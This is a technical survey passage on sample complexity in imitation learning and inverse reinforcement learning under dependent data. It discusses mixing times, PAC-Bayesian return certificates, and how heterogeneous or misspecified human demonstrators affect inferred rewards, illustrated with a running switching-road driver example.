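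Suppose an observer of the switching road must predict the same number every minute, and Y_t is 1 when the road is clear and 0 when it is dense. The best prediction is 0.5. The noise is then +0.5 while the road stays clear and −0.5 while it stays dense, and the average excess risk after N minutes is 0.25 × 19/N. If Y_t were a fair coin toss each minute, the noise would be just as large but would not persist, and the excess risk would be 0.25/N. In the first case, the observer could remove the noise by using the road's condition as a feature. When noise depends on the state in this way, the class of predictors is leaving out relevant information about the state, and slow mixing makes the resulting errors persist.

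When the noise persists, running stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only on observations spaced a few multiples of τ_mix log N steps apart is nearly optimal, even though it discards most of the data. With fresh noise, one can use every observation by running many copies of SGD in parallel, each on its own widely spaced subsequence, and averaging the results. Ordinary SGD with a constant step size processes the observations in order, and its error can be τ_mix times larger than necessary even with fresh noise. The factor of τ_mix can therefore come from the algorithm as well as from the problem or the proof.

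Experience replay, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, trains on randomly chosen past observations. For one Gaussian process, the paper proves that replay replaces τ_mix with √τ_mix in the rate at which the starting error decays. However, even in its most favourable case, the theorem requires at least on the order of 10¹⁹ features, while the supporting simulation used ten.

One cost of slow mixing remains even without noise, because a learner cannot know how to predict in states that the chain has not yet visited. Let ω ≤ 1/2 be the smallest long-run mean square of the features in any direction. For some chain, the excess risk is then at least

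ω(1 − ω)(1 − Cω/τ_mix)^N,

where C is a constant. This stays near its initial value until N is about τ_mix/ω and then falls exponentially. Here slow mixing imposes a waiting period and does not divide the sample size.

### A waiting period instead of a smaller sample

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for more general classes of functions under square loss. For a class with D parameters, the mean squared distance between the learned and the best predictor is at most a constant times V(D + log(1/δ))/N, once N exceeds a threshold that depends on mixing. The class must be convex or contain the true regression function. V is the variance of the noise measured over whole blocks, so it includes any correlation between steps. With fresh noise, V is σ². For the observer who predicts a single number, V is close to 0.25 × 19, which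 agrees with the lower bound.

Their proof still uses blocks, but combines them with Bernstein's inequality. Let g be the difference between the learned and the best predictor, r its root mean square and ‖g‖_∞ its largest absolute value. For noise between −1 and 1, blocks of a steps and L = D + log(1/δ), the argument gives, up to constants,

r² ≤ r √(VL/N) + a ‖g‖_∞ L/N.

The block length cancels from the first term because the variance of a block already accounts for the correlations inside it. The second term depends on the range of a block, which grows with a. If we know only that ‖g‖_∞ is at most 1, this term allows r² to be of order aL/N, so blocking still introduces a factor of a.

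Ziemann and colleagues avoid this by requiring, roughly, that functions with a small mean square are small everywhere. In the simplest version, ‖g‖_∞ ≤ c r^η for some constant c and some η between 0 and 1. The second term then contributes (acL/N)^(2/(2−η)) to r². The exponent is greater than 1, so this contribution becomes negligible compared with VL/N as N grows, whatever the block length.

Smooth functions meet this condition if the states cover their space fairly evenly. In d dimensions, a bump of height h and smoothness ν has a width of about h^(1/ν), so its root mean square is about h^(1+d/(2ν)). This gives η = 2ν/(2ν + d). When ν = 2, η is 1/2 in four dimensions and 1/6 in twenty, so the waiting period is much longer in high dimensions.

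The waiting period can be long in simple cases too. For bounded linear regression with fresh noise, it grows with the square of the block length. With a million minutes of the switching road, one feature for each road condition, noise of constant size and random sign, and δ = 0.05, the blocks must be 109 minutes long. The waiting period is then about 200,000 minutes, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

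### The expert's choices are fresh draws

Behavioural cloning uses logarithmic loss, so this theorem does not apply to it directly, but the same distinction does. Given the state, the expert's action is drawn independently of the past, which is why Belomestny and colleagues' lower bound contains no mixing time. It also means that, if the class contains the expert policy, the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to any parameter, taken at the expert policy, has mean zero at every step, whatever happened before. The sum of these derivatives determines the error of maximum likelihood in a long record, and its variance is the same as it would be for independent states.

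Suppose the observer must learn two probabilities on the switching road, one for driving fast when the road is clear and one for driving fast when it is dense. After N minutes, the expected divergence from the expert policy is about (1/N)(1 + 19/N), apart from a small correction unrelated to dependence. If the states were independent, the 19 would be a 1, so after 1,000 minutes dependence has raised the expected divergence by less than 2%.

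This suggests that the factor τ_mix in the leading term of Belomestny and colleagues' policy bound comes from the proof, at least for regular parametric classes that contain the expert policy. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues use this argument in their upper bounds. A finite-sample version would need something like Ziemann and colleagues' theorem for logarithmic loss.

Part of the factor of 19 returns if the class does not contain the expert policy. Suppose every candidate ignores the road and goes fast with a fixed probability. The best choice is 0.65, the average of the driver's two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5. The driver's randomness contributes 0.205 to the variance of each minute's choice, and the road contributes 0.0225. Only the road's contribution is correlated across minutes, so dependence raises the total from 0.2275 to 0.205 + 19 × 0.0225, or about 0.63. This makes the excess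 risk 2.8 times as large as with independent minutes.

GAIL compares long-run averages, which depend on how often each state occurs as well as on what the expert does there. For a reward that depends only on the road, the recorded average has the full factor of 19. But GAIL also assumes the learner can simulate the environment, so a learner could estimate the expert's choices from the record and take the state frequencies from the simulator. On this road, that would remove the factor. If actions affect the traffic, mixing matters in a different way, because the effects of a wrong action can last about τ_mix steps.

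Ziemann and colleagues' theorem is more directly useful for the regressions in GenPQR, which use square loss and so far have only a slow bound for dependent data. If the regressions use separate stretches of the record, with gaps between them, the theorem gives the faster rate for any convex class that satisfies the condition on ‖g‖_∞. If the class also contains the target's conditional mean, the noise is fresh and V has no mixing factor.

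### Adding the mixing time instead of multiplying by it

Maurer proposes a bound in which the mixing time is only subtracted from N. Consider all loss functions f with values between 0 and B that change by at most Λ times the distance between two observations. For a gap of a steps, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ every such f satisfies

E[f(X)] ≤ max_i f(X_i) + 2ΛG + Bφ(a) + Λ diam · e log(1/δ)/(N − a).

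G is the average distance from an observation to the nearest one at least a steps earlier, and diam is the largest possible distance between two observations. The coefficient φ(a) (unrelated to the reward features) is stricter than β(a) because it takes the worst past event instead of averaging over pasts. After a long enough gap, each observation is nearly a fresh draw, so we can use the record to estimate how often fresh draws land far from earlier observations.

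As stated, however, the bound is false for gaps longer than one step. A counterexample uses 40 minutes of the switching road and two loss functions, one equal to 1 on a dense road and 0 on a clear one, and the other the reverse. The distance between the two conditions is 1. In 13.5% of such records, the road never changes, so one of the functions has an observed loss of zero throughout, and G is also zero. With a = 15 and δ = 0.05, the remaining terms of the bound add up to 0.43, but the true risk is 0.5. The bound therefore fails in at least 13.5% of records, when it should fail in at most 5%.

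The error is in how Maurer's proof uses a martingale inequality. The inequality compares each outcome with its expectation given everything up to the previous step, but the proof substitutes the expectation given the record up to *a* steps earlier. Splitting the steps into *a* interleaved sequences and averaging over them repairs the argument, but multiplies the last term by *a*. The mixing time then multiplies log(1/δ), but still not the size of the class.

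One of Maurer's examples shows how much of the advantage the repaired bound keeps. A point moves around a cycle of N_0 = 100 positions, and at each step it jumps to a random position with probability 0.001. The point usually visits every position within the first 100 steps, but φ(a) takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 0.01. Suppose the learner is learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function of the position, with δ = 0.05. Leaving out constants, the leading term is about 330,000/N in a standard bound, 38,000/(N − a) in the repaired bound, and 208/(N − a) in Maurer's version. Maurer points out that G depends on how soon the process returns to positions it has already visited, which can happen long before it mixes.

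The bound does not suit experts who randomise, because it uses the largest observed loss instead of the average. For the original two-speed driver, the true policy has an average logarithmic loss of 0.57, but driving slowly on a clear road incurs a loss of log 5, or 1.61. A longer record would not remove this difference. The repaired bound might still be useful for a deterministic expert whom the learner can match almost perfectly.

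Online-to-batch conversion is another way to keep the mixing time from multiplying the size of the class. It compares the algorithm under study with an imaginary learner that chooses a hypothesis before seeing each observation. The gap between the algorithm's true and training losses is at most the imaginary learner's average regret plus the chance fluctuation in its losses. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) extends the method to dependent data by testing each hypothesis on an observation *a* steps later. The algorithm need not be stable, but the loss must change smoothly with both the hypothesis and the observation.

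The paper's general theorem has a fluctuation term of order √(a log(a/δ)/N), so the gap a still divides the sample size. In the final bound, a is only about log N, and the result resembles one for independent data. That choice assumes φ(k) ≤ K exp(−k^r) with r > 1. Ordinary exponential mixing is slower, so neither road satisfies the assumption. For 10,000 minutes of the switching road, log N is about 9, but φ takes 88 minutes to fall to 1/N on the paper's scale. Using the correct gap of 88 minutes makes the fluctuation term nearly four times as large.

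The size of the class affects these bounds through the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between the algorithm's distribution over hypotheses and a distribution fixed in advance. The bound of Chatterjee and colleagues adds a mixing term to KL, whereas a competing approach multiplies the two, and they argue that this makes their bound more favourable when KL is large. With their learning rate, however, the sum is of order (KL + a)/√N. Since KL + a is at least 2√(a KL), their bound cannot improve on one of order √(a KL/N), up to constants. For behavioural cloning, either form would also be slower than the 1/N rate that Belomestny and colleagues prove.

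### A certificate for a policy's return

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, compute numerical guarantees during training. A PAC-Bayesian bound covers a distribution over policies instead of a single policy, and its complexity term is again the divergence KL from a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Suppose there are n independent trajectories of T steps with rewards between 0 and R_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted return is at least the observed average return minus

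R_max √( τ_P (1 − γ^(2T)) (KL + log(√2/δ)) / (n(1 − γ²)) ),

where τ_P is a rescaled mixing time. The proof uses Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains.

The experiments cover four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collects 100 new trajectories of 500 steps, adjusts the distribution over policies to improve the guarantee, and computes a new certificate. Its returns were competitive with those of Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm it builds on. The certificates generally tightened during training, and on HalfCheetah they were informative within 100,000 steps.

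Another experiment on HalfCheetah fixed the assumed mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000, and the certificates reportedly remained meaningful even with large overestimates. The table uses the formula to show the margin in units of R_max for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, as in the experiments, if all 100 trajectories count towards the certificate. The largest possible return is about 99 in the same units.

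| Assumed τ_P | Margin if KL = 0 | Margin if KL = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 25.2 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 79.7 |
| Whole trajectories, no mixing assumption | 16.2 | 35.3 |

The last row applies the same PAC-Bayesian argument to whole trajectories, treating each return as one independent observation. This gives a smaller margin whenever τ_P exceeds about 196, so using a very conservative estimate of the mixing time is worse than not using mixing at all.

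Counting whole trajectories also avoids a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that changing step h of one trajectory changes the average return by at most γ^(h−1)R_max/n. This is true when the policy under evaluation generated the data. If another policy generated it, each return is weighted by the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. Changing one late action can then change the weight on the entire return by much more than the proof allows. A bound that treats the weighted return as a single observation needs only a limit on its size.

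A further difficulty in using such certificates for IRL is that the demonstrations do not record the true reward. An observer could certify the imitator's return under the learned reward, but not under the expert's true reward.

### Can an observer know the mixing time?

In simple cases, yes. If the observer knows that the switching road has only two conditions and that the chance of a switch is the same every minute, the observer can estimate the switching probability to within about 0.004 from 10,000 minutes of data. This puts the mixing time between 13 and 15 minutes.

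Without such knowledge, the record may not contain the slowest part of the process. Suppose the two-speed driver's road may also have a third condition, gridlock, which begins with probability 0.0001 each minute and ends with the same probability. If it does, the mixing time is at least 6,931 minutes instead of 3. But a 1,000-minute record that starts outside gridlock has a 90% chance of containing no gridlock, and it then looks exactly like a record of the ordinary road, which never has gridlock. Any method that gives an upper limit on the mixing time with 95% confidence on both roads must therefore report at least 6,931 minutes in about 94% of 1,000-minute records from the ordinary road.

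The published methods have the same limitation. Maurer notes that for finite chains, the amount of data needed by current estimators depends on the mixing time itself. He cites those of Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári and of Wolfer and Kontorovich. He also says that upper estimates of the mixing time require a record at least as long as the longest average return time to any state. By Kac's theorem, the average return time is 1 divided by the state's long-run share, so a state that occurs once in a million minutes requires at least a million minutes of data. For continuous states, Maurer says that only educated guesses are possible. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* gives an estimate of β(k) that converges to the true value as the record grows, but convergence alone does not give an upper bound on β(k) for a record of a given length.

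Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays. They also check features of the state and keep the largest estimate so far, because too low a value makes the certificate overconfident. On the switching road, the correlation between the driver's speeds in consecutive minutes is only 0.09, because most of the variation in speed is the driver's own randomness. The road's own correlation is 0.9, but an observer who looked only at speed might conclude that the process mixes almost completely within a minute. Checking the road as well would correct this, but only if the observer records it.

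Past data can also be a poor guide to what happens after training. Poudel tested a related penalty on 25 years of stock index data, using the difference in the share of crisis periods between training and deployment. The penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual loss of accuracy when Poudel calculated it from the crisis share that later occurred, but no significant correlation when it was estimated from the training data alone.

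Even with an unknown mixing time, a bound can give a rate. If the error is at most Cτ_mix D/N, doubling the record halves the bound whatever C and τ_mix are, which may be enough to compare methods or plan data collection. But showing that the policy learned from today's record is within 0.01 of the expert's requires a number for C and a reliable upper limit on τ_mix. Guessing τ_mix too low can be seriously misleading. For example, an observer who treated 10,000 minutes of the switching road as independent would report the share of clear minutes with a 95% margin of 0.0098, but that interval would contain the true share only about 35% of the time.

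Separate demonstrations can provide a certificate without an estimate of the mixing time. Suppose the observer sets aside 100 independent drives, learns a policy from the rest, and calculates its average loss on each of the 100. With losses in an interval of width 2.2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% margin of 0.27 for the expected loss on a new drive of the same length. That margin is wide, but the observer can calculate it, and it remains valid however slowly the traffic changes.

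## When the demonstrator is a person

A certificate from separate drives is valid only if each drive is an independent draw from the behaviour the observer wants to learn about. With people, that behaviour may be one person's or a whole population's, and the two need different data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that IRL usually assumes a single stationary policy describes the demonstrator. Records of human behaviour often violate this assumption, because datasets pool several people and each person changes over time.

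### Two kinds of driver

Suppose a road is always clear. Half of all drivers are brisk and go fast in 80% of minutes, and the other half are cautious and go fast in 20%. Each driver's choices are independent from minute to minute. An observer picks one driver at random, without knowing their type, and records them for a very long time.

For a driver of known type, β(k) is 0, but in the observer's record it is 1/2 for every k. Let B be the event that the driver goes fast in most minutes from time m + k onwards. Before the recording starts, B has probability 1/2. Twenty minutes of history identify the type with an error rate below 1%, and a longer history makes it practically certain, so the probability of B given the history moves close to 0 or 1. A larger k doesn't reduce this shift, because the driver's type never changes. No event's probability can shift by more than 1/2, because it starts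 as the average of the event's probabilities under the two types.

If each driver's own behaviour were dependent but mixing, β(k) would fall towards a limit of 1/2. With ten equally common types of driver whose long-run behaviour differs, the limit is 0.9. The block method gives no bound in either case.

We can still learn a great deal about a person from a long record of their behaviour. The table divides 10,000 minutes of recording among different numbers of randomly chosen drivers. It gives standard errors for the share of fast minutes, both for one brisk or cautious driver and for the population, whose share is 50%.

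| Drivers | Minutes each | Standard error, one driver | Standard error, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

A bound for independent trajectories applies to the population of demonstrators only if each trajectory comes from a different, randomly chosen person. For example, a hundred drives by one person support a guarantee only about that person.

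Fitting one policy to everyone can mislead, even with data from many people. Speed has no effect on the traffic here, so with λ = 1 the reward for going fast instead of slowly is the logarithm of the odds of going fast. This reward is 1.39 for a brisk driver, −1.39 for a cautious one and 0 for the pooled policy. The pooled reward therefore describes a driver who is indifferent to speed, although no driver in the population is.

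Pooled rewards can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This improvement is good evidence for the recommendations, but it doesn't show that the reward describes any particular traveller.

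### Fatigue, learning and new goals

One person can also behave like several people at different times. Suppose a driver's mood switches between brisk and cautious with probability 0.001 each minute, perhaps as tiredness comes and goes. The process is exponentially mixing, but its mixing time is 693 minutes even though the road never changes. A record of 10,000 minutes contains about ten spells of one mood or the other, so we can estimate the driver's long-run habits from it about as precisely as we could estimate a population's habits from ten people recorded for 1,000 minutes each.

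Hidden moods also undermine the argument that the mixing time need not divide the sample size, because that argument assumes each action is drawn independently given the recorded state. If the record leaves out the driver's mood, one fast minute makes another more likely, and the variance of the driver's average speed choice is about 360 times what it would be with independent minutes. Recording the mood would restore that independence.

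Learning causes a different problem, because someone who has learned to drive doesn't return to a beginner's habits. Suppose a driver's chance of going fast rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 10,000 minutes. If each choice is independent, β(k) is 0, but the process isn't stationary. The average over the whole record is 50%, which was correct only halfway through. To estimate the current habit, it is best to average roughly the last 450 minutes, which gives a typical error of 2.3 percentage points. A longer record doesn't reduce that error as long as the habit keeps changing at this rate.

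A permanent change in a driver's goal, such as when a new job makes punctuality matter, is like replacing the driver with another person. The old record contains no information about which goal comes next, even though it covers many minutes of behaviour.

### The same choices under different models

Entropy regularisation treats randomness as something the person values. Economists usually explain the randomness through dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart of IRL, in which the person always takes the best action but knows things the observer doesn't. Rawat and Rust explain that this gives the same softmax formula if the hidden influences add random shocks with an extreme-value distribution to the reward for each action. On this view, λ measures how much the observer is missing, and better sensors would lower it for the same driver. The standard model also requires the shocks to be independent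 over time, but an influence such as being late for work lasts the whole trip.

A wrong model of how the person chooses causes an error that more data cannot remove. The original two-speed driver, for example, goes fast 80% of the time on a clear road and 50% of the time on a dense one. Suppose the observer knows this policy exactly and also knows that driving slowly earns zero on either road. Each row of the table shows the reward for driving fast that follows from a different assumption about the driver. The last column shows the predicted frequency of driving fast on clear stretches of a road where speed doesn't affect traffic and the driver knows this.

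| Assumption about the driver | Reward, clear | Reward, dense | Predicted fast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.87 | −0.52 | 70% |
| The same with λ = 2 | 1.74 | −1.03 | 70% |
| The same with γ = 0.5 | 1.16 | −0.23 | 76% |
| Boltzmann-rational, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.61 | −0.78 | 65% |
| Entropy-regularised, believes speed never affects traffic | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |

A Boltzmann-rational person also chooses actions by a softmax, but over values computed as if every later choice would be optimal. This difference changes the inferred reward for driving fast on a clear road by 0.26. If the observer had to estimate the policy, the standard error of that reward would be about 0.25 after 60 minutes of driving and 0.02 after 10,000 minutes. So with more than an hour of data, the choice between these two common noise models affects the inferred reward more than sampling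 error does.

The temperature only sets the unit of the reward, so doubling it leaves the prediction unchanged. It matters if the observer wants to weigh the reward against something with its own units, such as the cost of fuel. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for either softmax model, a wrong temperature is the only misspecification that always preserves the ranking of all policies. An observer who needs only the optimal policy can tolerate more misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model still leads to that policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other. Someone who usually procrastinates when they would be better off not doing so fails this condition.

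The last row differs from the first only in what the driver believes. The observer can learn from the record how speed affects traffic, but the driver's choices depend on what they think that effect is. A driver who likes speed on clear roads and a driver who likes it less but expects it to help can produce the same record.

### Discounting

Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 had only a moderate effect in the table, but this is not guaranteed in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The later *Partial Identifiability* preprint proves that if actions affect the next state, any error in the discount factor, however small, is unsafe for at least one reward.

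The worst cases come from rewards with a very large shaping part. Suppose the f in the driver's true reward is −350 on a clear road and 0 on a dense one. The rewards then range from −194 to 157, but at γ = 0.9 the shaping part cancels against future rewards, and the driver goes fast on a clear road 80% of the time. At γ = 0.91 the shaping part no longer cancels completely, and the share falls to 23%. If f is instead 5 on a clear road and 0 on a dense one, the same change in γ moves the share by less than one percentage point. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but people are unlikely to have such finely balanced preferences, so it is only weak evidence of failure in a typical case.

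A more ordinary difficulty is that a person's choices may not fit any single γ. Many psychological studies find that people discount hyperbolically, for example by valuing a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. Someone who discounts this way prefers 100 today to 120 tomorrow, because the delayed reward is worth only 60. But they also prefer 120 in eleven days to 100 in ten, because those are worth 10 and about 9.1. Exponential discounting would require γ to be below 0.833 for the first choice and above it for the second. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

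Even with the right model, a small sampling error can reverse an inferred preference when someone is nearly indifferent. Suppose a driver goes fast in 50.5% of minutes on a road where speed doesn't affect traffic. An estimate from 10,000 independent choices falls below 50% about one time in six. The inferred reward is then wrong by only a few hundredths, but an algorithm that maximises it will always drive slowly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. The proof uses rewards very close to zero, which its authors expect to be rare.

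### What people never do

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, but people rule some actions out. Most sensible algorithms would treat these actions as very unlikely rather than impossible. This keeps the likelihood finite but doesn't determine the reward.

Suppose a driver has had 10,000 opportunities to overtake on a blind bend and has never taken one. With 95% confidence, the probability of overtaking is below 0.0003, so overtaking is worse than waiting by at least 8.1λ. Differences of 10λ and 10,000λ fit the data almost equally well. If the observer's candidates have p_min = 10⁻⁶, maximum likelihood gives 13.8λ, but this value is determined by p_min and does not measure how much the driver fears a crash.

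Like the reward bound, the policy bound is weak in states that the expert avoids. Say the driver meets black ice in one minute out of 10,000. A learned policy that was perfect everywhere else and as wrong on ice as p_min = 0.1 allows would have an excess risk of at most log(10)/10,000, or 0.00023. A guarantee of 0.012 wouldn't exclude such a policy. If someone then used it where ice is present 10% of the time, the excess risk could be 0.23. Careful people's demonstrations are especially incomplete in this way, because they spend the least time in the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

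### Demonstrators who make mistakes

If most people drive too fast in dense traffic, maximum likelihood produces a reward function that favours doing so. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the noise model with extra information, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's discounted average reward falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward compatible with all the limits. To give the limits a fixed scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

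Suppose the road is clear half the time whatever the drivers do, and the correct policy is to go fast on a clear road and slowly on a dense one. The true reward is 1/2 for each of these two pairs and 0 for the others. Ann is always correct on clear roads and goes fast or slowly with equal probability on dense ones. Bob is always correct on dense roads and chooses at random in the same way on clear ones. Each earns an average of 3/8 per minute, a shortfall of 1/8 from the correct policy's 1/2.

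With only Ann's record and her shortfall, the correct policy could still fall short by 1/4 under some compatible reward. Adding Bob reduces this to 1/6. But one of the remaining rewards gives 1/3 for each wrong action and 1/6 for each correct one, so the correct policy earns half as much under it as the policy that is always wrong. Even in this simple case, two imperfect demonstrators and correct limits are not enough to identify the correct policy.

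Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set if the limit on that person's shortfall is below a threshold. The threshold is the share of time the person spends in pairs that no one has visited before, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If someone spends 20% of the time in new pairs and the others have covered 100, the threshold is 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the scaling also makes the average reward very small when there are many pairs.

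They also bound the largest shortfall of the correct policy under any compatible reward. It is at most

min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ),

where d* gives the optimal policy's discounted state-action frequencies, and the minimum is over the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them. For each choice, d is the averaged frequencies and ε is the averaged limit. The bound is small if some mixture of people behaves nearly optimally and has a small limit. For Ann and Bob it is 5/8, much larger than the actual 1/6. Another theorem requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward there must be someone whose limit rules it out. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which the displayed bound is arbitrarily small while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error.

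All of this depends on reliable limits, and in most applications it is unclear who could supply them. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. The theorems also treat each person's state-action frequencies as known. Estimating these from a single long record makes the bounds depend on the mixing time again.

### Rewards that transfer

Rawat and Rust describe an economic study that inferred Danish consumers' car preferences under a very high tax and used them to predict the effects of lowering it. Without further assumptions, behaviour observed in one environment cannot guarantee that such a prediction is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can rank policies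 in opposite orders in the new environment.

The proof allows the reward to depend on where a move ends. Consider a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we cannot tell from a record of someone's moves on the slippery grid which reward they are following. On a dry grid, where the step always lands directly right, the first reward encourages it by giving 1, while the second discourages it by giving −1.

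Cao and colleagues showed that a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the two-speed driver has the reward with f = (5, 0), and the observer also watches the driver on a road where speed doesn't affect traffic. On that road the driver goes fast 40% of the time on clear stretches and 14% of the time on dense ones. The log-odds of going fast, −0.41 and −1.80, are the differences in immediate reward between fast and slow. On the original road the driver is indifferent in dense traffic, so the future benefit of speed there must be worth 1.80. Speed raises the chance of a clear road by 0.4, and γ = 0.9, so a clear road must be worth 1.80/0.36 = 5 more than a dense one. That determines the reward up to a constant. If speed raised the chance by only 0.04, the observer would divide by 0.036, and any sampling error in the 1.80 would have ten times the effect on the estimate.

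### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. The reward is linear in known features, and the expert follows the entropy-regularised model with a known temperature. In each environment, the curvature of the best achievable value measures how much a demonstration reveals about each direction of the reward. This curvature is zero in directions that correspond to reward shaping.

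The learner first cycles through all the environments. Once the estimate is reliable enough, it repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most information in directions where little has accumulated. After N demonstrations, with high probability, the learned reward's loss in every available environment is at most of order

d* d_U / N,

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the environments together can reveal, and d* is an effective dimension much like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound. The result requires the initial cycle to use at most half the demonstrations and limits how many the learner can request at a time. It needs no mixing assumption. The number of environments affects only the length of the initial cycle.

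For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the new environment relies on directions that none of the old environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments don't reduce this term.

Villin and colleagues also cover a human demonstrator who pursues a slightly wrong reward or has a different temperature from the one assumed. The bound then gains a term proportional to the person's loss under the true reward, which more data does not remove. For a small error in the temperature, this loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error. A temperature error causes a loss even though the ranking of policies is unchanged, because the measure includes the entropy bonus and rescaling the reward changes how random the behaviour is. The result still requires one nearby reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment,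 but false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting could make a different reward fit in each.

In simulations with ten very different environments, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. This loss was 0.126 for active selection from the start, 0.136 with an initial cycle, 0.196 for cycling throughout and 0.244 for learning from a single environment. These runs don't test the theorem's constants, because with the settings used, its condition for ending the initial cycle would require more than ten million demonstrations. The researchers instead gave the cycle a third of the demonstrations.

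The simulated experts also followed the assumed model exactly, which mattered in a test with 100 random mazes. Active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated expert moves at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. A person might search systematically for a way out, or stop trying, and the learner would treat either as a preference for certain squares.
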